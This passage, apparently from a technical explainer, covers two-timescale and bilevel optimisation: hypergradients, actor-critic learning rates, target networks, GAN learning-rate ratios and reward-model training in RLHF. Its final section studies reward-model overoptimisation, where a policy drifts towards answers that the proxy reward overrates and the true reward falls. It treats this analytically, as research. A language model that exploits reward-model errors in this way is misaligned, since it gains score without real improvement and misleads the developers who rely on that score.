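The formula also needs an invertible Hessian, so it fails if the inner loss is flat in some direction. It is exact only at u*(w). Hong and colleagues bound its error at any other u by a constant times the tracking error, so separating the timescales still matters.

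### When the correction is zero, and when it is everything

The correction has F_u as a factor. If the fast learner minimises or maximises F, F_u is zero at an interior u*(w) and the correction vanishes. Danskin's theorem covers the case where the two learners share one objective with opposite signs. Let L(w) be the maximum of F(w, u) over a fixed, bounded and closed set of u, and let F and F_w be continuous. If the maximiser is unique, the slope of L is F_w(w, u*(w)), even if u* lies on the edge of the set, where F_u need not be zero. If several values of u tie for the maximum, L can have a kink, and its slope in any direction is the largest slope of F with respect to w in that direction among the tied values of u.

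The earlier game with a stability threshold of τ = 2 is an example. Its function was −w²/2 + 2wu − u²/4, with best reply u = 4w. At that reply, the partial derivative in w is −w + 2u = 7w. Substituting the reply into the function gives 3.5w², whose slope is also 7w.

In adversarial training, the model can treat the attack as fixed if the attacker maximises the same loss that the model minimises and gets close to the maximum. Updates to a Lagrange multiplier can likewise treat the policy as fixed, because the policy maximises the expression that the multiplier minimises.

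An actor can ignore its critic's response for a different reason. The policy gradient theorem expresses the gradient of the expected reward in terms of the values that the critic estimates, without their derivatives, so an exact critic gives the exact gradient. Danskin's theorem does not apply here because the critic has its own loss.

At the other extreme, the outer loss may depend on w only through u. Then F_w is zero and the simple update never changes w. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) study a problem of this kind. The outer variable is a reward function, the inner learner trains a model to maximise it, and the outer objective is how well the trained model fits a dataset. They solve the Gaussian case exactly. For a single output, let the reward be −U(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the model's output and y the true value, plus an entropy bonus of weight 1 that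 favours spread-out predictions. Training then gives the model a variance of 1/(2U), so the best choice for data with variance σ² is U = 1/(2σ²), which penalises errors less when the data are noisier. For other problems they estimate the hypergradient by implicit differentiation, and they apply this method to tabular classification and model-based reinforcement learning.

### Differentiating through a few steps

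One can also differentiate through the inner steps that training actually takes, which is called unrolling. In the opening example, if each inner step moves u a tenth of the way towards w, a unit change in w changes u by 1 − 0.9^K after K steps. If every outer step starts from the u left by the previous one, u and w settle as follows.

| Unrolled steps K | Share of the response included | Final w | Final loss |
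|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.093 |
| 44 | 99% | 0.91 | 0.091 |

A single unrolled step removes about 80% of the avoidable loss. The result can be worse with many parameters, because unrolling captures more of the inner learner's response in some directions than in others. In a direction where the inner loss has a hundredth of the curvature, ten steps capture only 1% of the response. The estimate is therefore biased toward whatever the inner learner learns quickly.

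Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* how much damage a short horizon can do when the outer variable is the inner learner's own learning rate. A lower rate soon damps the noise in steep directions, so the loss falls within a few steps. It also slows progress in shallow directions, but the effect appears only much later. In their neural-network experiments, the outer learner set rates that were several orders of magnitude too small, even with a horizon of 100 steps. Their analysis of quadratic losses shows that the bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually both present in neural-network training.

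A longer horizon reduces the bias but makes each outer step more expensive, since the derivative has to pass back through every inner step.

### Replacing second derivatives with a penalty

Penalty methods let u deviate from u*(w) and charge for it. They minimise

F(w, u) + ρ · [G(w, u) − min G(w, ·)]

over w and u together, where the bracket is the amount by which u falls short of the inner optimum. In the opening example the bracket is (u − w)²/2. With ρ = 10 the solution is w ≈ 0.893 and u ≈ 0.911, and with ρ = 100 it is w ≈ 0.907 and u ≈ 0.909.

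The gradient in w is

F_w + ρ · [G_w(w, u) − G_w(w, u*(w))],

where the last term is the slope of the inner minimum, by Danskin's theorem. It contains only first derivatives, yet it still accounts for the response. For a given w, the penalised u differs from u*(w) by about −G_uu⁻¹F_u/ρ. This displacement changes G_w by G_wu times as much, and multiplying by ρ gives −G_wu · G_uu⁻¹ · F_u, the same correction as before. The method is a finite difference: it nudges the inner solution slightly and measures the effect.

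A larger ρ makes the difference more accurate but also multiplies the noise in it. It also makes the objective steeper, so the outer steps must be smaller to remain stable. The method must also track two inner solutions, u*(w) and the penalised u.

### Both levels in one loop

In the single loop of Hong and colleagues, the fast variable takes noisy gradient steps on G, and the slow one follows the implicit formula at the current u instead of at u*(w). They assume that G is strongly convex in u, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl. In terms of the slow step size β and the fast step size α, their results after k updates, or after a run of planned length K, are:

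| Outer loss as a function of w | β | α | Outer error | Squared tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | k^(−1) | k^(−2/3) | Squared distance, k^(−2/3) | k^(−2/3) |
| Convex | K^(−3/4) | K^(−1/2) | Excess loss, K^(−1/4) | K^(−1/2) |
| Smooth, possibly non-convex | K^(−3/5) | K^(−2/5) | Squared gradient, K^(−2/5) | K^(−2/5) |

The first row has the same exponents as Doan's bound for nonlinear pairs. The squared gradient in the last row is for the case where w is unrestricted. For an actor-critic method with a linear critic, Hong and colleagues prove that the gap in expected reward between the learned policy and the best policy shrinks like K^(−1/4).

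In the non-convex case, bringing the squared gradient down to 0.01 takes about 10⁵ samples at each level, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier double-loop method by Ghadimi and Wang needs about 10⁶ inner samples but only 10⁴ outer ones. Which method is better depends on how hard each kind of sample is to obtain. In training from human feedback with the reward model as the outer learner, inner samples are answers that the policy generates and outer samples are human comparisons, which are harder to obtain, so these counts would favour the double loop.

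### When the best response jumps

All these derivatives rely on a small change in w having a small effect on the inner solution. Suppose instead that the fast learner picks u between −1 and 1 to maximise wu. It picks 1 if w is positive and −1 if w is negative, so du*/dw is zero everywhere except at w = 0, where u* jumps. With the outer loss from the opening example and a start at w = −0.5, the hypergradient is just 0.2w. Gradient descent therefore moves w up towards zero, where the loss approaches 4. Any small positive w would bring the loss close to zero, but this can't be inferred from the derivatives at negative w.

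The same problem arises when a policy must maximise reward within a cost limit, because the best policy may not be unique and may change abruptly as the limit starts to bind. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) avoids this by redefining the outer objective as the average outer loss of the policy that a particular noisy training procedure returns. This average varies smoothly even if the best policy changes abruptly.

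This method estimates the gradient without differentiating through the training updates. It replaces every reward a, whose size is at most A, with either 2A or −2A, with probabilities 1/2 + a/(4A) and 1/2 − a/(4A) respectively. The average is still a, but the outer variable now affects the training run only through the probabilities of these coin flips. As in an ordinary policy gradient, the method then weights each run's outer loss by the derivative of the log-probability of its flips. To reach accuracy ε at both levels, it needs on the order of ε⁻⁸ samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is 10⁸ for ε = 0.1. One intended use is safe training from human feedback, where the outer level fits both a reward model and a safety-cost model to people's judgements.

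### The reward model as outer learner

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, write training from human feedback as a bilevel problem. The slow variable w holds the reward model's parameters, and u holds the policy's. The inner problem is to maximise the learned reward. The outer loss is the reward model's prediction error on pairs of outputs that the resulting policy produces:

F(w, u) = average over pairs from policy u of −log P_w(the judge's choice).

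Ordinary reward-model training uses F_w, which treats the pairs as given. Collecting fresh comparisons in every round keeps the pairs up to date but leaves out how a change in the reward model would alter the pairs the policy later produces. Chakraborty and colleagues add a term for this effect, using the implicit formula. Their algorithm takes K policy steps for each reward-model step, and the average squared hypergradient falls like 1/T over T outer steps, assuming exact derivatives.

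*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) avoids the second derivatives. The main penalty is the gap between the highest achievable learned reward and the policy's own learned reward. Keeping this gap below δ requires ρ to be of order 1/δ. The paper proves convergence for a nested loop that finds a nearly optimal policy before each outer step.

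They also point out a connection to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the policy produces its whole answer as one action and is trained with a KL penalty, the inner problem has an exact solution that expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting it into the outer loss gives the DPO loss, except that the compared answers come from the current policy rather than a fixed dataset.

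*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, January 2026) presents a single-loop version. It trains two policies side by side, each with its own critic. The first policy maximises the learned reward, and the second also lowers the outer loss a little. Each reward model update then raises the reward of the second policy's outputs relative to the first's, which draws the first policy towards outputs that reduce the outer loss.

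An entropy bonus makes the best policy unique. With a bonus of fixed weight, the reward model's steps shrink like k^(−2/3) and those of the policies and critics like k^(−1/2), while ρ grows like k^(1/6). The smallest squared gradient so far then falls like k^(−1/3), up to logarithms. To solve the original problem without a bonus, the algorithm gradually reduces the bonus toward zero, which slows the rate to k^(−1/10). Ignoring constants, reaching a squared gradient of 0.1 takes about 1,000 updates with the fixed bonus and 10¹⁰ with the shrinking one.

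Chakraborty et al. and Zeng et al. both assume in their proofs that the Hessian of the policy's objective is invertible everywhere. The standard table-based softmax policy, which Zeng et al. use in their analysis, does not satisfy this assumption, because adding the same number to the scores of all actions in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the objective is always flat in that direction.

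### A correct gradient of the wrong objective

The hypergradient is only as good as the outer loss. Suppose there are just two possible answers, one good and one bad. The starting policy writes each half the time, the KL penalty has strength κ = 1, and the reward model scores the good answer higher by g. The best policy then writes the good answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A judge always prefers the good answer to the bad one and flips a coin between identical answers, so the outer loss is

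2p(1 − p) · log(1 + e^(−g)) + [1 − 2p(1 − p)] · log 2.

A reward model that treats the pairs as given keeps raising g, and p approaches 1. Training with the hypergradient stops at g ≈ 1.2, where the policy writes the good answer only 77% of the time. It stops there because a better policy would produce more pairs of identical answers, and the judge chooses between those at random, which no reward model can predict. Allowing for the response thus makes the policy worse, because the outer loss measures how predictable the judge's choices are, not how good the answers are. The designer can choose another outer objective within the general framework of Chakraborty and colleagues, but they propose the prediction loss for human feedback.

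### Experiments with and without the correction

The correction has nevertheless helped in small experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that learned to walk, open a door and press a button. A program with access to the true reward stood in for the human judge and was set up to make some mistakes. The corrected method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods that retrain the reward model without the correction. The corrected method favors predictable comparisons, which may also have made the comparisons more informative.

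Shen and colleagues ran a more direct test on ten random games with 100 states, in which a leader and a follower had different rewards. The leader earned more reward with the penalty method than with a policy gradient that ignored the follower's response. They also trained agents on three Atari games, with the game score deciding each comparison. Compared with the original method for learning from human preferences, their method reached a similar score on Seaquest with steadier training, and it reached higher best scores on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man.

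Zeng and colleagues' first experiment closely resembles the opening example. The outer learner places a goal on a 10-by-10 grid, and the inner learner finds a policy that reaches it. The outer loss penalises distance between the goal and the centre but gives more weight to having a policy that moves down and right, so the best place for the goal is the bottom right corner. An update that ignores the policy's response to the goal accounts only for the distance penalty, so it moves the goal towards the centre. This update failed to reach the lowest loss, while the full algorithm placed the goal in the corner.

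In their language-model experiment, they trained a policy to write tweets with positive sentiment. The policy and the reward model were both small four-layer transformers. A rule-based program scored each text from −1 to 1 and labelled the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred. They compared the full algorithm with standard RLHF, which trains a reward model on samples from the initial policy and then freezes it, and with an update that alternates between the two models on fresh pairs but omits the correction. In the training curves, the full algorithm reaches clearly more positive sentiment than either. The comparison with the alternating update better isolates the effect of the correction, because both methods use fresh data. In standard RLHF, the reward model also falls out of date, which can lead to over-optimisation.

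None of these studies used a large language model or real human judges. With a large language model, the single-loop penalty method would have to train a second full copy of the policy. The benefit may also be smaller, because a strong KL penalty limits how far the policy moves when its reward changes. In the two-answer example, a small increase in g raises p by p(1 − p)/κ times that increase, so at a given p, a penalty ten times as large reduces the response that needs correcting for to a tenth.

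## How are the speeds of two networks set in practice?

Developers have five main ways to control how fast one network learns relative to another. They can give the networks separate learning rates, or update one several times for each update of the other. They can train one network alone before joint training starts, which is called warm-up. They can keep a moving average of a network's parameters. They can also train a network against an older copy of itself, called a target network, which they refresh at intervals.

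The first two controls change the timescale ratio in roughly equivalent ways. Ten small updates require ten times as many gradient computations as one large update, but none of them is large enough to overshoot. The equivalence also assumes that each update uses fresh data, because ten passes over one batch partly fit that batch's noise.

Warm-up, which trains the fast network before the slow one starts, doesn't change the ratio of their speeds. It removes the fast network's initial tracking error, which would fade anyway, but doesn't reduce the steady lag that builds up once both networks are training. So it helps only if a poorly trained fast network would do lasting damage in the first updates. A moving average of a network's parameters affects the dynamics only if training uses the average. Many GAN developers average the generator's parameters only to get a better final model, and don't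 use the average in training.

### A ratio of learning rates is not a ratio of speeds

Heusel and colleagues ran noisy gradient descent-ascent on

f(x, y) = (1 + x²)(100 − y²),

which has a saddle at zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 for both variables the run diverged, and with 0.001 for both it converged slowly. It converged faster with 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y, which looks like a separation of 100. But f curves 100 times as strongly in x as in y. Near the saddle the gradients are about 200x and −2y, so each update closes 0.0001 × 200 = 2% of the distance in x and 0.01 × 2 = 2% of the distance in y. The unequal learning rates made the two learners equally fast.

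Most large networks train with Adam, an optimiser that complicates the comparison further. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by about

a · m/√v.

Under Adam, multiplying the loss by 100 also multiplies m and √v by 100, so the step stays the same. A network therefore moves faster when its gradients are more consistent, not when they are larger. If a gradient has mean μ and random error of standard deviation σ, the average step is roughly a·μ/√(μ² + σ²). At equal learning rates, a network with σ = μ drifts by 0.71a per update and one with σ = 10μ by 0.10a, about seven times slower. Quadrupling the second network's batch size halves its σ and nearly doubles its speed.

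Heusel and colleagues extended their convergence proof to Adam by assuming that the average squared gradients stay constant. In real training these averages change, so the actual ratio of speeds can drift even when the learning rates are fixed. The loss can also link the two speeds. BEGAN, a GAN variant, continually adjusts its objective to keep the two networks' losses in proportion, and Heusel and colleagues saw no benefit from using separate learning rates with it.

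Fiez and Ratliff proved, for GANs with a gradient penalty and under standard assumptions, that no choice of learning rates can make a solution stable if the discriminator has fewer than half as many parameters as the generator. The generator can then change in some ways without affecting the discriminator's update.

### Why the critic is usually fast

The actor-critic method was one of the first applications of two-timescale theory, in 1997. The critic keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state s. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it computes the temporal-difference error

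δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The critic moves V(s) a small step in the direction of δ. The actor makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In Konda and Tsitsiklis's *Actor-Critic Algorithms* the critic is a linear function of chosen features, and the actor follows an approximate gradient of the expected reward.

The critic has the larger step size because the actor's gradient depends on the values of the current policy. In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) point out that the scheme then imitates policy iteration, a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and improving it.

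Suppose the critic lags behind the actor. The actor has just learned to succeed 80% of the time from state B, but the critic's value estimate for B is still 0.3. From an earlier state with an estimated value of 0.45, moving to B gives δ = 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 (with γ = 1 and no immediate reward). The actor therefore visits B less often, although B is the better choice, and the critic gets less data to correct its estimate.

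When the ratio of the two step sizes is fixed, the theoretical guarantee is weaker than convergence. Heusel and colleagues cite a result of DiCastro and Meir for a critic whose step size is a constant multiple Γ of the actor's. The actor keeps returning to a region where the gradient of the expected reward is small, but it may leave between visits. One part of the bound on that gradient shrinks like 1/Γ, while another, due to the critic's limited set of features, remains however large Γ is.

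A slow critic can also work. Bhatnagar and colleagues reversed the usual speeds, so the actor settles on the best action according to the current V while the critic slowly moves towards the value of taking that action. This imitates value iteration, another classical algorithm. They proved that the reversed scheme gets as close to the optimum as desired when the critic stores a separate value for every state. In their experiments, it performed about as well as the usual order.

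How much a lagging critic misleads the actor also depends on how the actor uses it. Generalised advantage estimation, the standard method in language-model training, adds up the current and later temporal-difference errors, multiplying each successive one by a further factor λ. If λ and γ are both 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving

advantage = G − V(s),

where G is the reward the finished answer actually earned. An error in V(s) then adds noise but does not change the average gradient, because V(s) does not depend on the action taken. With λ below 1, some of the later predictions remain, and their errors bias the actor.

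### Target networks

A critic that learns from temporal-difference errors is chasing a target that contains its own predictions, so every update also moves the target. A target network slows this down. The critic's current parameters u learn to match r + γV(s′), but an older copy w supplies V(s′). Some algorithms set w equal to u every few thousand updates. Others blend the copy at every update,

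w ← w + ρ(u − w),

with a small ρ. Either way u is the fast variable and w the slow one, and while w stands still the critic has an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets.

The delay slows learning. Consider a single state that gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself, with γ = 0.99, so its true value is 100. For a given copy w, the critic settles at u*(w) = 1 + 0.99w. Each copy therefore removes only 1% of the remaining error, so reducing the error tenfold takes 229 copies, or 229,000 updates at 1,000 updates per copy.

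Slow copying can't stabilize unstable reduced dynamics. Suppose a one-parameter critic values one state at u and the next at 2u, all rewards are zero, and the critic is trained only on the first state. With the target network's parameter fixed at w, the critic settles at u*(w) = 2γw. If γ = 0.9, each copy multiplies the estimate by 1.8, so it diverges however long the developer waits between copies.

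### Critics for language models

Two language-model systems from autumn 2026 gave the critic a higher learning rate than the actor. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites two-timescale theory to justify giving the critic five times the actor's learning rate and two passes over each batch to the actor's one, for a nominal speed ratio of ten. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, with a critic of the same size. The learning rates were 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 10⁻⁶ for the actor, a ratio of 15, although the paper's introduction gives 30.

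Both critics learn directly from the final reward, so neither needs a target network. Yang and colleagues train the actor with λ = 1, so critic errors add only noise. Shen and colleagues train theirs with λ = 1 − 1/(1.5T) for an answer of T tokens. At the first token, the actual reward has a weight of about e^(−1/1.5), or 51%, and the critic's later predictions make up the other 49%.

Both also limit how far the critic's predictions can move on each batch. Once a prediction has moved towards the reward by a set amount (0.2 in *T1*), its loss contributes no further gradient. A higher learning rate gets the critic to that limit sooner but does not raise the limit.

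A common measure of a critic's accuracy is explained variance,

EV = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G).

EV is 1 for a critic that predicts G perfectly and 0 for one that predicts a constant. In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the learning-rate ratio from 10 to 20, and EV rose from −39 to 0.11, but the actor's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks were the bottleneck, since a critic that learns to predict zero on tasks the actor always fails gives the actor no information about how to succeed.

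Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, worked out when a critic helps at all. Suppose the true values vary across states with variance P_B, the critic's errors have variance P_A, and luck in the rest of the answer adds variance R. If the errors are independent of the luck,

EV = (P_B − P_A)/(P_B + R).

Subtracting the critic's prediction leaves variance R + P_A, and subtracting a constant average leaves R + P_B. So a critic with negative EV makes the actor's learning signal noisier than it would be with no critic. In a test on the puzzle game Sokoban, EV stayed low for about the first 150 steps, and the actor learned erratically. Adding noise to a fully trained critic on another game, FrozenLake, lowered performance, which supports a causal link.

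### Does warm-up help?

Early critic errors can do lasting damage when the policy and critic share parameters. They often do, because the critic is often an extra output attached to the policy network, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to decide when to use a search tool, random early critic gradients corrupted the shared layers, and later training had to undo the damage. Skipping warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy on the question set HotpotQA by about 9 percentage points.

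Separate critics also benefit from being trained before the actor. Pan and colleagues trained the critic for 200 steps with the actor frozen, and the actor then learned faster and more steadily on both games. Replacing the critic with an average during the first 25 or 50 steps also helped. Much of the benefit therefore comes from not training the actor with a bad critic.

Yang and colleagues warmed up their critic on different tasks from those in the main run, where its EV settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without warm-up, EV began at −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. That run also used different tasks from the main run and a pass-or-fail reward instead of partial credit, so warm-up may not explain the whole difference.

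The choice of warm-up data matters because the critic soon has to judge answers unlike the initial policy's during joint training. Shen and colleagues pooled answers from weaker and stronger policies so the critic would see long correct answers, which the initial policy rarely produces. They also found that the critic's newly added output layer had much larger gradients than the rest of the network. Clipping the total gradient to a length of 1, a common setting for actors, therefore shrank the other layers' gradients too, so they raised the critic's limit to 10.

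The critic still has to track the actor after warm-up, because the right predictions depend on the policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that even GPT-5 was a weak critic when it didn't know enough about the policy it was judging. The paper's method first trains the critic against a frozen actor, then alternates between training the two.

### Removing the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes this loop. For each prompt, the policy writes K answers with rewards G₁, …, G_K, and answer i gets the advantage

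(Gᵢ − average of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

GRPO's average reward comes from the current policy's own answers, so it is noisy but never out of date. If an automatic checker supplies the reward, the policy is the only learner. If developers use a reward model and keep retraining it, the policy and reward model still form a training loop.

GRPO has no value network, so it samples extra answers to each prompt to estimate a baseline. A group provides no learning signal if all its answers earn the same reward, which happens to 66% of groups of eight on a task that the policy solves 5% of the time. Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage, so GRPO penalizes the correct first half of a failed solution as much as the mistake that followed.

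Shen and colleagues say that critic-free methods are widely used for reasoning models, citing 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi, among others. In their own comparison, however, a critic-based method scored higher. On a 397-billion-parameter model with several answers per prompt, it averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern GRPO variant. On a 35-billion-parameter model with one answer per prompt, which rules out GRPO, it reached an average of 80.9, while two critic-free alternatives peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined.

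Results for smaller models are more mixed. In Pan and colleagues' tests, PPO, a standard critic-based method, succeeded on 61% of FrozenLake games compared with 23% for GRPO, but GRPO was slightly ahead on mathematics, with 37.9% compared with 37.3%. Their own method, which uses the critic when EV is positive and the group average otherwise, beat both, with 68% on FrozenLake and 41.6% on mathematics. These results suggest that the critic is worth its extra loop when it can be made accurate, and that an inaccurate one is better switched off.

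### What the GAN experiments measured

The best-known experiments on separate learning rates come from GANs. Heusel and colleagues gave the discriminator and generator their own rates and called this the two time-scale update rule. They applied a local form of Borkar's theorem, which requires the frozen equilibrium and the reduced dynamics to be stable only for nearby starting points. The theorem's smoothness condition excludes networks with the common ReLU activation.

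Their title states that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, but the assumptions guarantee only convergence to a stable resting point. The earlier game with a threshold of τ = 2 satisfies those assumptions at the origin, where the slow player could still gain by moving alone.

"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure its results, and FID is now a standard score for generated images. It is the distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to the features an image-recognition network extracts from real images and the other to the features it extracts from generated images. A lower score is better.

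With DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, separate learning rates reduced the best FID from 21.4 to 12.5 on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and from 70.4 to 57.5 on bedroom photographs. On the small images of CIFAR-10, it fell only from 37.7 to 36.9. But in all the DCGAN runs the generator had the larger learning rate, 50 times larger on CelebA. Heusel and colleagues argue that the generator may still disturb the discriminator only a little. That is possible, but they did not measure it, and the theorem's condition is on the step sizes themselves.

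In a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, separate rates improved the FID from 29.3 to 24.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 20.5 to 9.5 on bedrooms. The discriminator had three times the generator's rate and made one update per generator update, a nominal ratio of three. The original method used equal rates and five discriminator updates per generator update, a nominal ratio of five, so the new method had less separation. It also needed less computation per generator update, and the scores compare runs of similar length in minutes. Together, these experiments show that tuning two rates beats tuning one, but they don't show that a faster discriminator is better.

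Fiez and Ratliff tested the ratio more directly. They kept the generator's schedule of learning rates fixed and gave the discriminator τ times that rate. They combined this with a gradient penalty of strength μ and a moving average of the generator's parameters, and repeated each setting three times. These are the mean FIDs when the average keeps 99.99% of its old value at each update. (The printed formula swaps the two weights, which would average almost nothing.)

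| τ | CIFAR-10, μ = 10, 150,000 updates | CIFAR-10, μ = 1, 150,000 | CIFAR-10, μ = 1, 300,000 | CelebA, μ = 10, 150,000 | CelebA, μ = 1, 150,000 | CelebA, μ = 1, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 7.07 | 7.01 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 18.5 | 6.05 | 5.86 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 17.7 | 5.93 | 5.59 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 18.5 | 6.43 | 5.70 | 5.21 |

Most of the gain comes from raising τ from 1 to 2, and τ = 4 is best in every column. The weaker penalty is better throughout. Averaging matters most on CIFAR-10 at equal rates, where raising the share kept from 99% to 99.99% improves the final FID from 26.1 to 22.4. At τ = 4, the same change improves it from 20.7 to 17.7.

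The Dirac-GAN shows why a larger ratio can be worse. With a penalty of 0.3, its error decays at a rate of 1.2 when τ = 8. The rate peaks at 1.67 near τ = 11, where the circling stops, and falls to 1.07 at τ = 16. Beyond the peak, the discriminator follows the generator so closely that the penalty slows the generator by flattening the discriminator's slope.

Since the generator's learning rate was fixed, a higher τ also meant a higher absolute rate for the discriminator. Part of the improvement may have occurred because the discriminator was learning too slowly at τ = 1.

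Fiez and Ratliff wrote that by 2020 many GAN papers used separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator. Practitioners also commonly kept one shared rate and preset the number of discriminator updates per generator update, without examining that ratio closely. Gradient penalties and generator averaging had also become common in training.

### Is the fast learner keeping up?

In one DCGAN run with equal learning rates, Heusel and colleagues saw the discriminator's loss fall while the generator's rose. But each network was changing the other's task, so loss curves from joint training don't show how to set the two networks' speeds.

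A better test is to freeze the slow network and measure the fast learner's loss on fresh data from it. The developer then trains a copy of the fast learner on more of this data until the loss stops falling, and measures the loss again on data the copy has not seen. If the learning rate stays the same during this extra training, the drop in loss is mostly due to lag. Lowering the learning rate afterwards removes much of the remaining noise, and the further drop shows how much that noise was raising the loss.

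The comparison matters because a large error in the critic may not be visible from the loss alone. Suppose a policy's success rate has risen from 50% to 60% on every prompt, but the critic still predicts 50%. The critic's mean squared error on fresh answers is still 0.25. Extra training would lower it to 0.24, and the difference of 0.01 is the square of the critic's error of 0.1.

Explained variance can't detect this kind of lag, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the variance of G − V unchanged. It can also be low without any lag, since even an exact critic scores only P_B/(P_B + R), which is low if most of the outcome is luck. Shen and colleagues used a check that would reveal a uniform error. They froze a trained actor and critic, generated new answers to each prompt, and plotted the critic's initial prediction against the average reward.

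The freezing test works less well for a discriminator without a penalty. Such a discriminator may have no equilibrium when the generator is frozen, as in the Dirac-GAN, so its loss can keep falling for as long as training continues.

When an equilibrium exists, the test also measures the fast learner's actual speed, including the effects of Adam, curvature and batch size. Near the equilibrium, the excess loss is proportional to the squared tracking error, so if the excess halves every 35 updates, the fast learner removes about 1% of its tracking error per update. In joint training with one update each, it then lags its target by about the distance the target moves in 100 updates.

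## What happens when the policy outruns its reward model?

Every finished answer provides a new training target for the critic, but updating the reward model requires new judgements, so the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains. As the policy's answers change, the reward model has to extrapolate from the comparisons it was trained on, and some of its scores are then too high. Policy training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not their scores are accurate, so it moves the policy towards these errors.

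The square root of the KL divergence is one measure of how far the policy is from the reward model's data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grows roughly as the square of the number of updates. Its square root therefore grows at a roughly constant rate, as the lag formula assumes.

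Suppose each policy update adds 0.01 to this distance and the reward model closes 5% of it per update. The distance then levels off at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If the developer instead retrains the reward model fully every 100 updates, the distance climbs from zero to 1.0 before each retraining. Keeping it from exceeding 0.2 would require retraining every 20 updates, with new labels each time. If the reward model is never retrained, the distance grows without limit, and halving the policy's learning rate only doubles the time to reach a given distance.

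### From lag to lost reward

A small model shows what the lag does to the gold reward. Let w be some feature of the policy's answers, such as their level of detail, and let the gold reward be w − w²/2. More detail helps up to w = 1, where the reward is 0.5, and hurts beyond that. The reward model has only seen answers near some level u, so it has learned the slope of the gold reward there, which is 1 − u, and it extrapolates in a straight line. The policy follows this slope, and fresh labels pull u towards w:

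dw/dt = 1 − u, du/dt = τ(w − u).

Both start at zero. Here τ is the reward model's speed divided by the policy's.

| τ | Highest w reached | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | No limit | Falls without limit |
| 0.1 | 3.40 | −2.37 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.46 |
| 4 or more | Never passes 1 | Approaches 0.5 |

If the reward model is frozen, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward peaks at w = 1, returns to its starting value at w = 2 and keeps falling. If the reward model updates slowly, the policy overshoots badly before the reward model's slope changes sign and brings the policy back.

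In these equations, the lag does only temporary harm, because the eigenvalues have negative real parts at every positive τ and the policy and reward model always settle at w = 1. This result is optimistic for language models, because one that has spent a long time exploiting a bad reward may no longer produce the varied answers it would need to recover.

### Fixed reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall with a fixed reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

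With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at d = a/b. All of the gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its best value. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly, and its gain is gone at about 7.4 times the best KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

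Random scoring errors alone would not produce this fall. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions, then raising the proxy by one unit raises the gold reward on average by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of each unit gained in the reward model's score is real improvement and the other half is error, but the gold reward never falls. For it to fall, there must be errors of another kind, such as ones that grow as the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training data.

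A larger reward model or more labels raised the peak gold reward. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at which gold reward peaked.

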